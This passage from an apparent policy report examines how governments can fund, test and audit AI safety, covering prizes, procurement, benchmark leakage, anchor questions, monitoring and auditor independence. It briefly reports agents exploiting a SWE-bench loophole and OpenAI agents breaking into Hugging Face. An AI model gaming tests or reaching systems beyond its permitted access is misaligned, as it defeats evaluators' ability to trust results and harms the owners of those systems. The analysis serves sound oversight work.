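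The organisers had anticipated part of this problem. In the final, a repair had to withstand the crashing inputs found by every team. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that this encouraged teams to repair the underlying fault. The rules also banned unrealistic repairs, such as removing every instruction that frees memory to fix one memory error. The organisers admitted that they could not rule out loopholes in the formula, and they prohibited teams from exploiting any that turned up. That ban is useful but vague, so a public prize would need an independent panel to apply it.

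DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, had a much worse loophole. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports that a competitor simulated an entry that did nothing and concluded that such an entry would have finished third. Any government can run this check on its own scoring formula before announcing a prize. Under the milestone above, a model that always answers "I don't know" scores zero and fails.

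### Europe's contests for larger models

The EU's AI contests have awarded prizes for promising plans, and their main numerical requirement has been model size. AI4Europe's *Large AI Grand Challenge* describes the first contest, which offered small and medium-sized companies up to four prizes of €250,000, each with 2 million hours of computing on specialised chips. Companies had to show experience with large models and submit a strategy. According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, the winners had 12 months to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters, and had to release it for non-commercial use or publish their findings. Rehse and Valet criticise the contest for ignoring safety. One winner, now called Dragon LLM, has since produced a new model design that needs less computing, according to the European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough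 European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers*.

The second contest raised the numerical requirements. According to CINECA's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), the planned model must have at least 400 billion parameters, and the applicant must have a record of building models with more than 100 billion. The winner gets up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year. In June 2026, the European Commission chose EUROPA, a group led by the Italian company Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). EUROPA won on the basis of a proposal, so the contest's results won't be known until the model is built.

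A parameter count is easy to check, but it does not measure quality, and a developer can raise it without making a model better. It is also an imprecise guide to scale for the modular designs the contest calls for, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 20 billion for each token takes about 1.8 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. One that uses all 400 billion takes 20 times as many. Only the second would exceed the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The contest does require compliance with the AI Act, but a developer that wants to sell a model in the EU has to comply anyway, so this requirement does little to reward safety.

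Germany's innovation agency SPRIND asks for a larger improvement and leaves more to human judgement. In July 2026, it selected ten teams for a €125 million contest. Each had to present an approach that promised a tenfold gain on at least one important measure, such as energy use or the amount of training data needed. Each team gets up to €3 million, up to six then get €8 million more each, and up to three get a final €15.5 million each. At each stage, a jury reviews technical reports and other evidence and decides whether a team should continue, change direction or stop (SPRIND, *Next Frontier AI Challenge*, 2026).

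The SPRIND contest is closer to a series of grants than to a prize, because each payment comes before the work it finances. It suits research that nobody knows how to score yet. A contract that paid automatically for a tenfold gain on one measure would be easy to exploit. A team could, for example, submit a model that used a tenth of the energy because its answers were short and useless, which a jury would notice. However, a rejected team can't use a score to show that it should have won. ResearchConnect's *SPRIND Challenge* lists controllable and auditable systems among the contest's interests, so safety research can qualify, but a team can also advance on efficiency alone.

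### Buying safer products

Rehse and Valet's main example of successful pull funding is the advance market commitment for a pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a bacterium that causes pneumonia. The commitment guaranteed a fixed price for a vaccine that worked, which made it less risky for companies to develop one. Companies earned the money through sales, so the vaccine had to attract buyers as well as pass a test.

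A government could do the same for AI by promising to buy licences from developers that reach a safety standard. For example, 100,000 staff licences at €20 a month for two years would be worth €48 million. If a bad model passed the test by luck, public employees could stop using it and the government could keep most of the money, whereas a prize would already have been paid out. The comparison with vaccines is limited because medical regulators already knew how to test whether a vaccine works. Users can also easily tell that a chatbot is unhelpful but not that it would help a terrorist, so purchases add a useful check on quality but hardly any on rare dangers.

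Ordinary procurement can also reward safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the US Defense Department lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for the AI it buys. It proposes that vendors take part in tests before the department awards a contract, including attacks on their systems by an internal team, and that testing continue during use. The tests would resemble real tasks, such as identifying objects in satellite images or making decisions under time pressure, and would also measure how well people work with the system. The memo suggests adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research.

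Procurement tests have an advantage over prizes for general safety, because the buyer knows what the system is for. An agency that wants to summarise benefit claims can test on benefit claims, so the score measures roughly what it appears to measure. But procurement gives developers a weaker incentive. A €50 million contract with a 20% profit margin is worth €10 million to the winner, which may be enough to get a developer to fix a known weakness. It would not persuade one to spend €30 million on research with a 15% chance of success. The agency should set a minimum safety score and choose on price among the products that reach it, so that a low price can't make up for a poor safety result.

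### When to pay for the work instead

A government should prefer prizes to grants if it trusts its test more than its ability to choose whom to fund. Suppose it offers the €200 million prize from the first example, but half of the awards go to models that pass the test without being safer. Each real improvement then costs €400 million on average. If the government instead gives four developers €30 million each, but chooses so badly that their combined chance of success is 30% instead of 60%, it spends €120 million for a 30% chance, which also comes to €400 million per success.

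A public funder should probably trust the test more for factual correctness or software repair. It has no test that deserves this trust for whether a model will deceive its operators or escape their control, and a large prize would attract the people best able to exploit a bad one. A prize also pays nothing for some of the most useful results in a young field, such as proof that a popular safety method doesn't work. Competitors have reason to keep their methods secret until they win, while a grant can require researchers to publish as they go.

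Grants can also pay for the missing tests. *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*, from the British agency Innovate UK, offers funding for sets of test questions and the software to run them in health, life sciences and materials research. Benchmarks can also influence grants. The agency's *AI Champions* grant scheme defines frontier AI partly by record benchmark performance. A flawed benchmark does less damage in that scheme than in a prize, because a high score does not trigger the payment.

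A government could use the same approach for safety by first funding one group to build a test and another to try to pass it without making a model safer. If the second group succeeded, the government would have spent only two grants and could fix the test before offering €200 million to anyone who passed it.

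## Keeping a metric valid after it is adopted

A team that tries to beat a test before it is adopted can find only the tricks that work at the time. Once duties or payments depend on the test, developers with far more money will keep looking for new tricks, and their models will change in ways the test's designers never considered. The body responsible for the metric therefore needs staff and a budget to maintain it for as long as it is in force.

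### Private questions

A regulator can publish a sample of its questions, so that developers know what to expect, and keep the rest private. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that sharing a representative subset of tasks helps outsiders spot problems without giving away the whole test. Sharing transcripts also helps. SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair, has public logs of what the agents on its leaderboard did. When people discovered that agents could exploit a loophole in the software's version history, they used the logs to work out how much the loophole had affected the results.

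Questions are hard to keep private when a model runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can record everything the evaluator sends. NIST launched its AITE programme in July 2026, in which developers submit models to a closed test environment and outside organisations supply data that nobody else can see (NIST, 2026). NIST plans to publish each model's name and scores, with the uncertainty in those scores. Taking part is voluntary, and the programme started with three tests and results from a single model. The leading companies may be reluctant to hand over their most valuable models, so a regulator will probably have to test those on the companies' servers and replace the questions more often. If each question has a 5% chance of leaking every month, about 46% will leak within a year but only about 14% within three months.

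### Anchor questions

New questions may be harder or easier than the ones they replace, which makes this year's scores hard to compare with last year's. Test designers deal with this by keeping some questions, called anchors, in both versions.

Suppose a test has 500 questions and a pass mark of 90%. After a year, the regulator replaces 400 questions and keeps 100 as private anchors. Last year's models averaged 85% on both the anchors and the 400 retired questions. This year's models average 88% on the anchors and 82% on the new questions. The anchors haven't changed, so the models have improved by about three points and would probably have scored 88% on the retired questions. That makes the new questions about six points harder, so a pass mark of 84% on them is roughly as demanding as the old 90%.

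Adjusting scores by adding or subtracting points fails near the top of the scale, where adding the 6-point difference would raise a model from 96% to 102%. Comparing odds is safer. The odds of a right answer are 88 to 12, or 7.3, on the anchors and 82 to 18, or 4.6, on the new questions, so the odds are lower by a factor of 1.6 on the new questions. The old pass mark of 90% has odds of 9. Dividing by 1.6 gives 5.6, which is a new pass mark of about 85%.

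The regulator needs results from many models to do this. Chance moves the measured improvement on 100 anchors by about five points (one standard deviation) with one model a year, and by about one point with 20 models a year whose mistakes are independent.

A leaked anchor does more damage than an ordinary leaked question. Suppose the models haven't improved and would still score 85% on unleaked questions, but 40 of the 100 anchors have leaked and every model now gets those right. The models score 91% on the anchors and 85% on the new questions. The regulator wrongly concludes that the new questions are harder and lowers the pass mark for everybody.

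A regulator can look for leaks by tracking the difficulty of each anchor question separately. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe statistical models that estimate how difficult each question is, and NIST illustrates the approach with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. If 40 anchors suddenly become much easier while the other 60 stay the same, the regulator should retire the 40.

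### Signs that a metric has stopped working

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, want oversight bodies to check continually whether each metric still measures what it is supposed to. One warning sign is sudden saturation, when scores jump to near the maximum. Models saturated GLUE, a language benchmark released in 2018, within about a year.

Another sign is that the differences between leading models shrink. At a true score of 98%, a test of 500 questions has a standard error of 0.6 points, so a ranking of models between 97.5% and 98.5% is mostly chance. The test is then a poor basis for a prize, but it may still serve as a pass mark, since the aim of the rule is for every developer to fix the problem and every model to pass.

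The most serious sign that a metric is no longer valid is a score that keeps improving while real outcomes don't. Suppose the share of fraud requests that models help with falls from 10% to 2% on the test, while the number of such requests doubles. Fraud cases involving chatbots should then fall from, say, 200 a year to 80. If police still record 190, the test may no longer be valid, or police may have become better at recognising when a criminal used AI. The regulator can find out by having reviewers grade models' responses to a random sample of real fraud requests. If models help with nearly 5% of those, which would account for the 190 cases, the test is understating how often models help with fraud.

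This check works only for common harms. For rare ones, such as a mass poisoning, a regulator has to rely on repeated expert testing and on reports of failed attempts.

### What NIST found about monitoring

Comparing scores with outcomes requires data that mostly don't exist yet. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST, March 2026) draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories: whether a system still works as intended, whether its service is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society.

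Participants said the field lacks trusted standards for monitoring. To detect that a system has got worse, a company needs a baseline and a rule for how large a deviation should trigger a review, and participants saw gaps in both. The company also needs to know which answers were right, but correct labels for real conversations are often late, expensive or unavailable. Monitoring can also expose users' private information. Participants called models with downloadable weights "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

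Incident reports are a weak substitute. Existing databases each use their own criteria, there is no central place to report, and companies have little incentive to disclose their failures. One participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A regulator's count of such incidents would therefore partly reflect how much the press covered AI that year.

Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how common each problem is. Still, a regulator could close several of the gaps by law, for example by defining a reportable incident, requiring developers to report incidents on a standard form, and giving one office the job of counting them.

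### Retesting after updates

Rao and colleagues also list what should trigger a new evaluation as an open question. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues offer a partial answer. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, for example because the developer has given the model a new tool or sends some users' requests to a different one. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind every finding, and that a finding lapse automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds. Auditors would review slow-changing things like a company's safety culture at intervals, examine major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically.

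Retesting only on a fixed timetable can miss harmful changes between tests. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new certification for AI agents with quarterly retesting. That is frequent by current standards, but an agent could still run for almost three months after a harmful update before it was retested.

A regulator could require a short automatic test after every update and a full test only when the short one raises an alarm. Suppose a model that passed the full test has a true success rate of 95%. The short test has 300 questions and raises an alarm at 22 or more failures. If the success rate falls to 90%, the short test will detect the drop about 95% of the time. If nothing has changed, it will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time, or two to three times a year for a company that updates weekly. It will miss a fall to 93% more than half the time. The regulator should therefore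 also pool the results of successive short tests and compare them with those of the version it approved, so that small declines can't add up unnoticed.

Developers can also plan their changes with the regulator. According to Gasser and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI-enabled medical devices provides for a "Predetermined Change Control Plan", which sets out in advance how a device will change and how the company will check each change. This suits a device with one purpose. A chatbot developer could make such a plan for routine changes to filters, but probably not for a new model whose abilities it can't predict.

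### Expiry dates

Gasser and colleagues propose putting a sunset clause in every major evaluation framework, so that a benchmark expires unless someone validates it again. This shifts the burden of proof to those who want to keep the benchmark. Without an expiry date, critics have to prove that a metric has failed before officials will replace it, and the officials who chose it have reason to defend it.

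The law also has to specify what happens if the date passes before a replacement test is ready. Developers would gain by delaying the review if the duty then lapsed, and slow officials could block the whole industry if no company could release a model until they had finished. A reasonable default would be to keep the old test for six more months and add expert red teaming at the regulator's expense, which would give the regulator a reason to hurry.

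Revalidation has to use evidence that doesn't share the original test's faults. Gasser and colleagues recall the Hubble Space Telescope, which sent back blurred images in 1990 because its mirror was misshapen by just over two microns. Engineers had tested the mirror before launch, but they had calibrated their instruments badly and had no effective independent check. A regulator would repeat their mistake if it checked an AI judge's scores against a second test that used the same judge. The regulator could instead have experts grade a sample of answers, and confirm that the test still gives a failing score to a model that its developer has deliberately made unsafe.

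### Procedures in place of fixed numbers

Besides expiry dates, Gasser and colleagues propose using several metrics that constrain one another, each covering one aspect of a system, because a single score hides trade-offs. For hiring software, they suggest measuring accuracy, equal selection rates between groups, and stability across different sets of applicants. They also want the law to specify procedures instead of target numbers. Their example is a platform that judges its AI by user engagement, which the AI can raise by promoting divisive content. They propose that engineers, independent researchers and affected users meet periodically to ask who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure.

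One proposal is that when a metric loses validity, regulators should ask why it ever seemed adequate, as well as finding a new one. An evaluation body's main job would be to examine the tests themselves. Existing institutions can't work this way yet, and the proposal leaves it to other scholars to identify which bodies and incentives would make it possible.

A procedure doesn't tell a regulated company what to build. A developer about to spend $140 million on a training run wants to know what the model will have to achieve when it is finished nine months later. A rule that a panel will consider who is harmed doesn't help much, and a panel without a numerical threshold can also favour one company over another. The secrecy of the US government's classified benchmark has already led to suspicions of favouritism.

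A law can fix a number for a limited time and set a procedure for revising it. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's compute threshold through a set procedure, and China replaces its questions every month while keeping its 90% pass mark. Gasser and colleagues go too far in arguing that a system organised around a predetermined number can't adapt when the number proves inadequate. A law could, for example, keep each pass mark for 18 months, require six months' notice of a new one, and judge every model by the mark that applied when its developer submitted it. Developers would know the subject, format, scoring rule and pass mark in advance, and only the questions would stay secret.

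The regulator would still need an emergency exception, because it can't wait out the 18 months if somebody publishes a way for unsafe models to pass the test. It should be able to suspend the test immediately, but it should have to publish its reasons and let developers appeal. The case for a panel is much stronger for harms that nobody can measure well, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, because any fixed number would be mostly arbitrary.

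### Who should run the tests

Whoever runs a test needs enough access to do it properly and enough independence to report a bad result. These requirements often conflict because developers have the most access and the least independence.

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only "black-box" access, meaning they could send prompts and read the answers but not examine the model's inner workings. Few companies took part, all voluntarily, and evaluators relied on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

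Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

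Their argument for auditing whole companies is still convincing. An auditor can accurately describe a company's best-known product but miss a riskier model that only its staff use. An audit of ChatGPT, for example, would have missed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were part of internal research.

| Who runs the test | Access | Conflict of interest | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
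| Developer | Complete | Wants to release its model and look safe | Outsiders repeat a random sample of tests |
| Auditor paid by the developer | Whatever the contract allows | Wants the next contract | The regulator assigns the auditor and collects the fee |
| Government institute | Whatever developers offer or the law requires | May protect national companies, punish unpopular ones or avoid offending those that grant access | A legal right of access, and published methods |
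| Publicly funded laboratory | Usually the same as any customer | Wants its grant renewed and may prefer striking findings | Long-term funding, and publication of all results |

Paid auditors are the most likely to expand quickly, but developers can shop around for a lenient one. Hiring several auditors helps a developer even when all of them are honest. A service whose true score is 89% has a 17% chance of passing a 1,000-question test with a 90% pass mark. If its developer hires five auditors and publishes only the best report, the chance rises to 61%. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts to prevent this kind of shopping. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

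No single arrangement suits every task, so it makes sense to divide the work. Developers could run the short tests after each update, and auditors assigned by the regulator could check a sample. A government institute could hold the private questions and test for dangers that involve classified information. A publicly funded laboratory, which has no stake in a particular test, could decide whether the metric is still valid when it comes up for renewal.

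### Guidance on running benchmarks

Test results depend less on who runs the test when everyone follows the same procedures. In January 2026, NIST released a draft guide, AI 800-2, for organisations that run automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST says automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation need. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points to the gap between AI agents' benchmark scores and how reliably they work in practice.

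NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a guide to automated evaluations in July. The guide leaves out red teaming, tests of agents, the design of new evaluations and the interpretation of results. Official guidance is therefore most developed for automated evaluations, which were already the easiest part of the work to standardise.

NIST's next draft, from August, helps organisations assemble their own evaluations from a set of tests instead of using a universal one, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This is useful for a hospital choosing a system for its own patients. But a pass mark in law needs a universal test, because scores from different tests can't be compared without anchors or something similar.

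### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

The United States is about to try voluntary audits by paid auditors. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

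The companies agreed on dates in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
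| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the controls are supposed to prevent models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in.

Desai objects that the Accord doesn't specify who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or leave its greatest risks out of the audit contract. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the objection is sound. Two companies could both keep the Accord's promise even if one audit was far more thorough.

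The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the auditors to check. Those standards are internal, so a company with low standards could get a better report than one with high standards, and a regulator could not yet use these audits to compare companies. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing.
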